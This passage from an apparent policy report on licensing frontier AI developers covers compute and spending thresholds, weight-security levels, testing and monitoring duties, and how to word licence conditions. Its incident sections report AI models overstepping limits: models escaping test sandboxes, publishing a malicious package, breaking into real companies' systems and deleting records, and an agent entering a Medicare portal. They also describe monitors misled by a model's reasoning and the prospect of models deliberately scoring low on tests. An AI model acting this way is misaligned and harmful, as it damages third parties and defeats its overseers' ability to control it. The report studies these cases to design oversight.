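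Models also tend to do better when they use more computing power on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount usually makes up for training a model with about a hundredth of the compute. A company would have to pay for the extra computation with every answer, which would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users. But it could be affordable for a few internal research projects, where a regulator might have most reason to worry.

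Even if regulators solved these counting problems, a fixed threshold would become outdated. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. The computation that chips deliver per dollar also doubles roughly every two years. Together these trends halve the cost of a given capability about every six months. A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would cost about $600,000 four years later, close to the forecast of $1 million by 2028 that *Certified Safe* quotes.

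The regulator would then want to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, but also to raise it to avoid licensing everyone who owns a few chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) states two conditions for a training threshold to work: dangerous models must need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and models below the threshold must remain harmless. Better methods of spreading a training run across many small clusters would undermine the first condition, and reductions in the compute needed for a given capability undermine the second. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes that training compute remains useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but can't support a whole regulatory regime. That seems right. Training compute is a reasonable basis for deciding who should talk to the regulator, but the regulator can't safely ignore a developer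 just because it used little.

### Capability and spending

A capability threshold refers directly to what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds in their safety frameworks, each defining capabilities that call for stronger security and tighter control of deployment. But before training there is no model to test, so using the threshold to decide who needs a training licence requires forecasting what the model will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

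Officials could also define the threshold relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Officials wouldn't have to keep revising this definition. But it was designed for deciding which developers need an audit, and it would work badly as the only threshold for a licence. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would drop out of the licensing system once it was more than a year behind the best, even though it was as dangerous as before.

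Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to decide who is covered by looking at a company's budget. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Legislators can follow the budgets of so few companies much more easily than changes in training methods.

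A company might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They concede that their threshold could miss dangerous models if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. Efficient developers are the difficult case, since a company that distils a rival's model for a few million dollars stays far below the threshold.

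A revenue threshold would be easier to check against a company's accounts, but it could miss a developer that spends heavily and keeps its best model to itself, because that developer may have little to sell. Spending is therefore the better measure for deciding which companies need a licence. The law could add compute and capability as alternative thresholds, so that a cheap but dangerous project also needs one.

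### Tiers and exemptions

Legislators can set different requirements for those above a threshold. *Certified Safe* suggests increasing scrutiny with the amount of compute, from a simple report to full certification. The regulator could also apply the rules to a project slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design. This discretion would make it harder for developers to avoid the rules by staying just below the threshold, but they would be less certain in advance of what the law required.

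ControlAI's three licences have different thresholds. A developer needs a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and must show how it would manage risks and shut down a dangerous system. Cloud providers and data centres need a compute licence if they operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, and must track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Companies that build on a licensed model need an application licence, which they get automatically if they don't significantly increase the model's capabilities.

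The data-centre threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second is low. A cluster of that size would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match it, for roughly $3 million at the 2023 price of $30,000 each. The executive order of 2023 required reports only from clusters a thousand times as powerful. A low threshold does make it harder to split a training run across data centres, because ten such clusters working together could finish in about four months. But the regulator would have to license many data centres unrelated to frontier AI.

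The application licence could also create a lot of work for little safety. Under the American version of ControlAI's proposal, applicants would declare the purpose and sector of each application, with automatic approval for those similar to ones already licensed. For most small software companies, this would amount to registration.

ControlAI would also ban some capabilities, even in models below the compute thresholds. No AI would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its designated environment or improve other AI systems, and developers would need a safety case for any capabilities of concern. The bans are worded very broadly. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would apply to a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software. ControlAI's ban on AI that improves other AI seems to cover this, which would make ordinary engineering work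 unlawful.

### Three hard cases

Models with published weights, models used only inside a company, and foreign developers are difficult for any licensing system, but each design handles them differently.

| Design | Published weights | Internal use only | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's activity licences | Covers the original training, but can't control private users | Covers training above 10^25 FLOP | Covers use of licensed data centres |
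| Approval of each model in *Certified Safe* | Requires approval before publication | Requires approval, but breaches are hard to detect | Has no clear route for a model already trained abroad |
| Company threshold of Ball and Ramakrishnan | Covers large publishers, but not small ones | Covers the company's use of any model | Can cover the company, but needs assets or sales to enforce against |

The authority can't recall published weights, so the tests before release must cover what others could do to the model. *Certified Safe* says a developer planning to publish the weights should fine-tune the model during testing, as a malicious user might. This kind of retraining typically needs less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

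The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a research programme at the University of Cambridge, would ban unlicensed training and require an independent audit before open-source release. A general exemption for open models would be a mistake, even though researchers and small companies benefit from them. The European Union exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, as the law firm BCLP explains in its briefing *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

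A company licence has the clearest advantage for internal models. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A release licence doesn't apply, and a training licence applies only if training the model took enough compute. The danger may also depend on the other software and staff involved in the trading, which a company licence can cover. The licence should still require the developer to get permission before especially risky uses, or the authority might learn about them only at its next inspection.

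A foreign developer can train its model where the authority has no inspectors. *Certified Safe* relies on a regulator that watches the training, so a model trained abroad would lack the authorisation and records that the later gates require. A workable system would need a separate route for such models, perhaps with more testing to make up for the missing supervision. The authority has more influence if the developer rents domestic data centres or wants to sell its model in the country. If the developer just posts the weights online from abroad, the authority can act only against those who host or use them domestically, whatever threshold it sets.

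### Effects on entry and competition

The main economic objection to licensing is that it protects incumbents, partly because a permit has a fixed cost, as Biber and Ruhl noted. If an application cost $20 million in testing, legal work and security, that would be 2% of a $1 billion budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Delay matters too. *Certified Safe* observed in 2024 that no company's lead at the frontier lasted more than a year, so a three-month wait could use up a quarter of that lead.

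Some evidence from older industries supports the objection. *Certified Safe* reports that approval systems can favour "larger, older producers" even when those companies haven't captured the regulator. Companies that bring many products for approval tend to get faster decisions and need less evidence, presumably because they have a record with the regulator, which a new company lacks.

*Certified Safe* also says approval regulation stifled nuclear energy in the United States, but acknowledges that stagnant electricity generation may have contributed to the industry's decline. The example therefore shows that licensing and stagnation can occur together, but not how many companies the licences kept out.

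The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while the agency approved many more drugs. This suggests that a regulator can speed up as it gains experience. But these figures leave out the clinical trials that come before the review, which can take a decade, and the companies that never applied because they couldn't afford to.

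The usual reply is to set the threshold high enough that small companies don't need a licence. A start-up with a $50 million budget would be far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. Companies that reach the frontier are seldom poor. Elon Musk's xAI, a recent entrant, was valued at $24 billion in May 2024. For a company like that, the cost of chips is a much greater barrier than the cost of a licence.

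This reply is convincing for a spending threshold but weaker for a fixed compute threshold, which would reach smaller and smaller companies as training became cheaper. Raising the threshold would spare them but also exempt models as capable as those that once needed a licence. Tiers ease this trade-off. A small developer just above the lowest threshold could file a short report and run a few standard tests, and would need a full licence only if the tests found a dangerous capability. *Certified Safe* also proposes subsidies for small and new companies, funded by industry fees. If a small company's model proved dangerous, the authority could help pay for the full licence, but it shouldn't waive the requirement.

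## Choosing the safety duties

Once the law defines who needs a licence, the authority must decide which safety duties to impose on licence holders. Developers have already written many of the possible duties into their own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve promise safeguards on the models they deploy, and eleven promise to protect the models' weights. Only nine say when they would halt a deployment, and eight say when they would halt development.

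According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. A licence condition would take away that choice. The authority therefore has to decide which commitments should be compulsory and identify safety duties the companies left out.

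### Before training

A risk assessment guards against a training run that produces a dangerous model nobody had planned for. The developer writes down what the model might be able to do, how that could lead to severe harm and what would prevent it. METR found that the frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The authority should check that the developer finished the assessment before the run began and that its forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong. The assessment covers only the dangers the developer has thought of, so even a careful developer may miss some.

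Naming an accountable officer addresses the risk that nobody in a large company is responsible for a dangerous decision. Pathogen laboratories already have a responsible official in this role. At an AI developer, the officer would sign off each hold point and have the power to stop a training run. Lorica thinks it reasonable to hold specific decision-makers accountable. Signed decisions are good evidence of compliance, and a record of the officer's refusals is better evidence. But the company that wants to go ahead pays the officer's salary, and an officer who can't stop anything would only take the blame when something goes wrong.

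Protecting the weights is probably the most expensive duty at this stage. The developer has to arrange it before training, because it can't quickly move a half-trained model to a more secure facility.

### Security levels for model weights

A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. The protection a developer needs depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of all lower levels.

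| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
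| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit on output can protect the weights even after an attacker has got in. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and the only link out of the secure system physically can't carry more than one megabyte per second. An intruder in control of every computer inside would need two million seconds, or about 23 days, to send out a full copy, which should give the developer time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, though. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive.

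Graded levels suit a licence because the authority can tie them to what a model can do. It might accept SL2 for a model that adds little to what criminals can already do, and require SL4 for one that could help design a biological weapon. SL1 and SL2 would work fairly well as a checklist, since the experts largely agreed about them, but the experts hardly agreed at all about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND warned that its lists were not a compliance regime, and at SL4 and SL5 the authority would learn more by hiring a team to try to steal the weights than by checking off measures.

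*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack commentary, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. SL5 was impossible when RAND wrote in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in "enclaves" on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could make it infeasible to spread a training run over several sites. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

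The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections. If the authority waited for a dangerous model before requiring SL5, the developer couldn't comply in time. The licence condition would therefore have to require a plan with dated milestones long before anyone knew whether the milestones were necessary.

Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the knowledge of how to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways for attackers to obtain a developer's research insights. Some of these insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival that obtained them and had enough chips could train a similar model.

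### During training and internal use

Tests at set intervals can catch a dangerous capability that appears partway through training, while the developer can still tighten security or stop. The intervals should be measured in compute, because a larger cluster does more training in a month. A developer that tests at 10^25 FLOP and again at every doubling will have tested four times before it reaches 10^26. The authority could compare the dated results with the forecasts in the risk assessment. But an unfinished model can look safer than it is, because it may not yet have learned to use tools or work through long tasks. Only seven of the twelve frameworks commit to tests that draw out a model's full capabilities.

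Isolation of test environments prevents a model from damaging outside systems while the developer is training or examining it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out detailed practices for testers, after its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. A licence could take over most of them:

- The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
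- Before the real test, the tester asks the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't complete its task often looks for another way.
- The prompt says what the model may not do ("You should not access the internet"), which is safer than telling it that it has no access.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it leaves the permitted scope.

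Logs of these checks are easy to inspect, but a correctly sealed sandbox can still have a flaw nobody knows about. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used such a flaw to escape during an evaluation. Some tests also need internet access, so their safety depends mostly on the monitor.

Anthropic's account supports a further duty, to check the training tasks. In reinforcement learning, a badly built task can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. When the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems. An inspector could ask for this figure every quarter, although a company that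 checked less thoroughly would report a lower one.

Human oversight of automated AI research is meant to keep models from building their successors faster than people can check the work. This possibility is close enough that Thiergart and colleagues treat a company approaching fully automated research as the main user of SL5. A developer would show compliance with records of who approved what and how much they actually read. The likely failure is that people will approve work without scrutinising it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flawed training tasks as false alarms when automated monitors had correctly flagged them. Requiring a human signature on every change would make this worse. It seems better to reserve a few decisions for people, such as starting a large training run, weakening a monitor or giving an agent access to weights, and to require two people to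 approve each.

### Before release

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to keep the public from getting a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and they need a threshold. In OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is sensible because, if the comparison were with current tools, each new model would look only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and none might ever reach the threshold. The evidence would include trials in which people with basic training attempt parts of the work with and without the model. Such trials are slow, and tests detect only the dangers their designers look for.

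If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers that block them. An authority can measure the cost of defeating these safeguards more easily than it can check a promise that they are "robust". In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get each one to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An authority could set a minimum cost and repeat the test. The cost of an attack could drop sharply once someone published a cheap method, so a single measurement at release would not be enough.

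Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. The developer gives the model to a small group, watches what happens and widens access when it meets criteria agreed in advance. Access lists and dates show whether the developer kept to the plan. But in April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. One careless participant can undermine the controls on a small release, and early users may have versions with weaker safeguards.

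### After release

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse and misbehaviour that did not appear in testing. The developer can show what share of the model's activity it watches and how quickly staff deal with alerts. An inspector can also insert records of known bad behaviour to see whether the monitor finds them. Too many false alarms can make a monitor unusable. Anthropic, for example, leaves some of its classifiers out of cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much.

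Incident reports let victims protect themselves and let other developers look for the same fault. The authority can check whether a report was on time by comparing it with the company's internal logs. However, reports written quickly are less accurate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. By September the company had concluded that its models were more at fault than it had thought. It would help to require a brief notice at once and a fuller report later, as the pathogen rules do. Lorica, who supports reporting of serious incidents, points out that some details could help attackers if they became public, so the authority may need to keep parts of a report confidential.

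A duty to be able to withdraw a model limits harm that has already begun. Developers can demonstrate this ability in a timed drill that includes copies on cloud providers' servers and copies in internal use. Their assurances are weak evidence, because every developer will say it can switch a model off. Withdrawal becomes much harder to order once hospitals or power companies rely on the model, so the licence could require a tested fallback, such as an older model. The duty achieves almost nothing for models with published weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

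### Throughout the licence

Protecting staff who raise concerns costs very little and helps the authority find out what the company has hidden, such as a model in secret internal use. The licence can require a direct channel to the authority and forbid contracts that stop employees from using it. Inspectors can read the contracts, but they will struggle to tell whether the protection works, because a year without reports may mean that nothing was wrong or that everyone was afraid to report. A company can also punish someone through a dull assignment or a missed promotion.

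Without records, neither the company nor the authority can reconstruct what a model did. The simplest way to check a company's records is to pick an old training run at random and ask for everything about it. The volume of records is a problem. When Anthropic searched for further break-ins, it scanned 481 million transcripts, and 9.2 million of them needed a second look by one of its models. Old transcripts can also contain sensitive material that could attract thieves.

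Financial security means proof that the developer could pay for the harm it causes, through insurance, a bond or money set aside. California's requirement of $5 million for automated vehicles is a small example. Insurance compensates victims, and it might also encourage caution if safer developers paid lower premiums. An insurance certificate is also among the easiest documents for an authority to check.

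Lorica doubts that the market would work, because insurers have little history from which to price the risk. For a policy that pays $1 billion after a catastrophe, the annual premium before the insurer's own costs should equal the expected payout, which is $10 million if the annual probability of a claim is 1 in 100 and $100,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. Nobody can currently show which probability is nearer the truth. Insurers would also have to separate faults in the model from mistakes by the company that deployed it.

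Insurance can't be the main protection against catastrophe, because the damage would far exceed the money available to cover it. It makes more sense for ordinary losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after an AI agent breaks into a company's systems. A reserve could also pay to keep the model's weights secure if the developer went bankrupt.

### Limits on the pace of capability growth

All these duties are meant to make each step in capability safe. A limit on capability growth would control how quickly a developer takes those steps, even when each one passes its tests. The idea has reached the US Congress as a clause in the SAFE AI Act.

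The case for a pacing duty is that safety work takes time and can fall behind. This happened at Anthropic in early 2026, when it was producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them. The company froze changes for about a month to overhaul its checks, but some flawed tasks still got through afterwards. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, so Anthropic says it wants the whole industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. A leading company's support is weak evidence for such a duty, as it was when Altman called for licensing in 2023, but Anthropic's account of the backlog is better evidence because it was embarrassing to admit.

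Critics reply that a limit delays useful models as well as dangerous ones and helps competitors that the authority cannot regulate. Lorica raises the question of competition, though he accepts short delays to finish safety tests.

Defining the limit may be the greater obstacle, because a limit on compute does not account for better methods. Suppose a licence allowed a developer to at most double its training compute each year. *Certified Safe* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a year of better methods would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. Combined with the permitted doubling, the effect would be that of about 5.7 times as much compute.

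A limit on test scores would follow capability more directly. However, developers could make their models score lower on purpose, and a model may improve slowly at most tasks but quickly at cyberattacks. A ban on AI that improves itself would have to distinguish a single useful improvement from an improvement to the process that produces later ones. Lorica asks how to classify an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results, and it's hard to see how a court could decide.

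A more workable version bars the developer from starting its next large training run until it has fixed the serious faults found in the last one and its monitors cover the new model. Anthropic did something like this internally when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set exit criteria for teams to meet before they returned to product work. An authority could check such criteria. People who want a true limit on growth would find this too weak, because a company that fixed its faults quickly could go as fast as it liked.

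### Testing the catalogue on the incidents of 2026

Four cases that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provide the clearest test of these duties. In each, a Claude model was attempting a hacking exercise against a fictional target, in an environment built by the same outside company. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

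Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

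Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and a connection check before each run takes little effort. However, the mistake was in a contractor's environment, so the licence condition must also make the licensee responsible for outside testers. In addition, none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

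Live monitoring could have shortened the incidents considerably, because each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour, which is encouraging, though the company built them after the first incidents came to light. An existing monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it was misled by the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, however, the reasoning helped, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm. A licence condition on monitoring should therefore require developers to run monitors both with and without the model's reasoning.

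Several other duties would have done little to prevent the attacks. Anthropic's tests before release did not show that misbehaviour this severe was possible. Securing the model weights would not have helped, since nobody stole anything from Anthropic. The safeguards on its public products might well have blocked the attacks, but testers had switched them off to measure what the models could do. A licence that applied only at public release would not have covered at least the attacks by unreleased models. In a later replica of the Mythos 5 exercise, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80%, so better training doesn't yet remove the need for containment.

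The main failures in the Australian case were in detecting the breach and reporting it. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the country's health statistics agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

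The delay lasted 83 days, and different duties apply to different parts of it. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so a reporting deadline would not have helped, but live monitoring could have. The failed attempt at the statistics agency was a warning, and a monitor that checked the agent's actions against its permitted scope might have stopped it there. A ban on internet access would have been the wrong remedy if the research needed public websites.

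The remaining 29 days were a reporting failure. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If a licence had required notice within three days of discovery, Australia would have known by 15 August. The condition would have to cover foreign victims, since an American licence might otherwise require notice only to American officials.

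Even then, someone had to read the message. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after it was sent. A licensing authority with a duty officer would fix these delays more cheaply than another condition on the company would.

### A method for choosing

The incidents suggest that an authority should start from a particular harm and trace the events that lead to it. In the break-ins, a connection was open, a model used it, and the activity continued for hours without anyone stopping it. Each of these events suggests a duty. Starting from a list of duties that sound sensible is riskier, because the authority might have required more tests before release without addressing the open connection.

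Where two duties break the same link, the authority should prefer the one it can check. An inspector can establish in an afternoon that test environments have no internet connection, whereas verifying that a model will not misuse a connection is still a research problem. Ease of checking is not sufficient by itself, because an insurance certificate is easier to inspect than a sandbox but requiring one would not have stopped any of these incidents.

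The last step is to drop duties that cost more than they achieve. The probabilities are mostly unknown, so it is more honest to calculate how likely the harm would have to be for the duty to pay for itself:

break-even probability = annual cost ÷ (size of the harm × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a duty costs $20 million a year and would cut the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth. The duty breaks even if the yearly probability of the catastrophe without it is $20 million ÷ $10 billion, or 1 in 500. The authority then has to judge only whether the probability is higher or lower than that, which is still difficult but much easier than naming an exact figure. If the duty cost $1 million a year, the break-even probability would be 1 in 10,000, and few people who take the danger seriously would object to the duty.

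The share of the risk that a duty removes depends on which duties are already in force. Two monitors that both rely on a model's written reasoning can fail at the same time for the same reason, so the second adds much less than its results alone would suggest. A second monitor that checks only the model's actions may add more, even if it performs worse on average.

On this test, any first licence should require isolation, live monitoring, records, prompt incident reports, and SL3 security with a dated plan for reaching a higher level. Appointing an officer with the power to stop a run costs little. Protecting staff also costs little and is worth keeping as a duty, even though nobody can check it well. Compulsory insurance against catastrophe should wait until someone can price it, and a fixed yearly limit on compute should wait until someone can define it.

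## Wording a condition so that it can be met, checked and enforced

When an authority decides to require a developer to protect model weights, the wording of the licence condition determines what the developer's engineers must do and whether a court could find that they had failed to do it.

### Three ways to write the same duty

A prescriptive condition names the measure to take. A performance-based condition sets a result and leaves the means to the licensee, and a management-based condition requires the licensee to make and follow adequate arrangements of its own. The specimens below are illustrations with invented figures. The first puts the duty to protect weights in prescriptive form:

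> The licensee must keep every copy of the weights on servers listed in its security register, require multifactor authentication for access to those servers, and limit their combined outbound connection to one megabyte per second.

An inspector could check this in a day by reading the register, trying to log in and measuring the connection. The developer also knows exactly what to buy. But because the number is fixed, a thief who would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights would need only 2.3 days if the developer later builds an equally capable model of 200 gigabytes, and the developer would still be complying.

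A performance-based version avoids this by fixing the time instead:

> The licensee must limit the outbound connection so that a complete copy of the weights would take at least 20 days to leave.

The permitted speed now depends on the size of the model:

maximum speed = size of the weights ÷ minimum time

Twenty days is about 1.73 million seconds, so the limit is roughly 1.2 megabytes per second for the two-terabyte model and 0.12 for the smaller one. Nobody has to rewrite the condition when models shrink. But it covers only one route, and a thief could still carry the weights out of the building on a disk. A result that covered every route would need a different kind of test:

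> A test team that the authority has approved, with 60 days and a budget of $2 million, must fail to remove a usable copy of the weights.

If a test team tries once to steal a model's weights and fails, that is weak evidence of good security. If the team had a 30% chance of success on each attempt, the developer would pass a single test 70% of the time and three independent tests in a row about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The authority would need many expensive tests to tell good security from mediocre security. A plain ban on losing the weights would be even worse, because the developer might never find out about a theft.

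The management-based version borrows its central phrase from British nuclear licences:

> The licensee must make and implement adequate arrangements to protect the weights against the attackers described in its threat assessment. The arrangements must cover staff, contractors, buildings, networks and hardware. The licensee must test them every six months and correct the weaknesses it finds. It must obtain fresh approval from the authority before weakening any part that the authority has approved.

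A condition that requires "adequate" security covers dangers that no official could list in advance, such as an engineer with a grievance and a way into the server room. Smith suggested in 2024 that licences require access controls, insider-threat programmes and hardware-level protection for weights. Insider-threat programmes are almost impossible to prescribe in detail, because what works depends on who the staff are and what they can reach. The drawback of the broader wording is that compliance depends on how "adequate" is interpreted.

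Prescriptive wording fits measures that experts agree on and that will not soon be out of date, such as those in RAND's two lowest security levels. Performance-based wording fits results that the authority can measure at a reasonable cost, such as the speed of a connection. Management-based wording fits the rest, including most of the measures that would stop a hostile state. A sensible condition on model weights would combine a short list of compulsory measures, a limit on how fast the weights can be copied, and a duty to make arrangements against all other threats.

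Management-based conditions have a mixed record in older industries. In British nuclear licensing, they have suited very different sites but have also produced too much paperwork. A company's arrangements can also be no better than its understanding of the hazard, as the live anthrax shipments from Dugway showed. AI developers understand their hazards less well than microbiologists understand anthrax, so a management-based condition for them should always include at least one test that the licensee doesn't design.

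### Starting with principles and adding rules

A condition that sets a result can be vague or specific. "The weights must be secure" and "copying the weights out must take at least 20 days" both set a result, but a developer could argue for months about whether it had met the first.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A licence that had included the fine-tuning rule in 2024, for example, would have tied developers to one training technique even if a safer one came along. Principles adapt better but cost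 more to enforce.

The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, though it says a few requirements could be rules from the start. Regulators and third parties would watch closely how developers complied, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Over time the requirements should probably become more specific. Policymakers would set a limit on how specific each requirement should be and decide who should specify it.

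This advice rests on seven assumptions. The first three are that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. The next two are that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last two are that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

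The claim that regulators can judge better than they can prescribe is often true, but it is the one most open to doubt. An inspector who couldn't design a secure data centre can still notice that one developer has separated its networks and another hasn't. But comparison only helps if at least one developer is doing the job properly, and with perhaps five to ten companies at the frontier, all of them could share the same weakness. In 2026, models from three of the leading developers broke into real systems during tests. An inspector who had compared those developers' test environments a year earlier might have found them all reasonably normal.

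The assumption about incentives also makes the rest of the advice more expensive to follow. A developer in a hurry will read a vague duty in its own favour, so principles work only if someone has the time and knowledge to object. A legislature that adopted the principles without paying for inspectors would probably do worse than one that wrote a few crude rules and had junior staff enforce them.

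The assumption that developers can cope with uncertainty seems reasonable for companies that spend over $1 billion a year on research. It is weaker for a small developer that may have one lawyer and needs a licence only because its model turned out to be dangerous.

Still, starting with principles seems right for most duties in a first licence, because incidents tend to show which rule was missing. Before 2026 an authority might reasonably have required only that developers isolate their test environments. After the break-ins it could add that someone must check for an internet connection before every run. The American pathogen rules grew in the same way after Dugway. No comparable experience yet supports detailed rules for stopping the most capable states from stealing weights, so that part of the licence should stay general for longer.

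### The parts of a condition

Whatever its form, a condition has to specify seven things. The right-hand column of the table shows them for the limit on copying time.

| Part | What the wording must settle | Example for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Which company answers, and for whose acts | The licensee, including for copies held by cloud providers and outside testers |
| Act or result | What the licensee must do, avoid or achieve | Keep a complete copy from leaving in under 20 days |
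| Time | When the duty starts, recurs and ends | From the first copy saved in training until the licensee deletes the last one |
| Standard | How anyone can tell success from failure | Measured speed of the connection, set against the size of the weights |
| Record | What evidence the licensee keeps, and for how long | Monthly measurements, kept for five years |
| Exceptions | What the licensee may do anyway, and whom it must tell | Encrypted transfers to another approved site, logged beforehand |
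| Variation | Who may change the condition | The authority, in writing and with reasons |

A condition should state when its duty applies, which is easy to forget. *Planning Conditions* (Board and Smith, 2026), guidance from the body that decides planning appeals in England, reports that the clauses saying what must happen and when are "often missing" from the conditions that councils propose. The end date needs as much thought as the start. A developer may stop offering a model after a year, but its weights would still be as useful to a thief, so a duty to protect them only "while the model is in use" would end too soon.

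The requirement to keep a record makes the condition easier to enforce, because a missing measurement is itself a breach that an inspector can prove in a few minutes. Without that requirement, an inspector who suspects that the connection was too fast last March has to reconstruct the speed from whatever logs survive.

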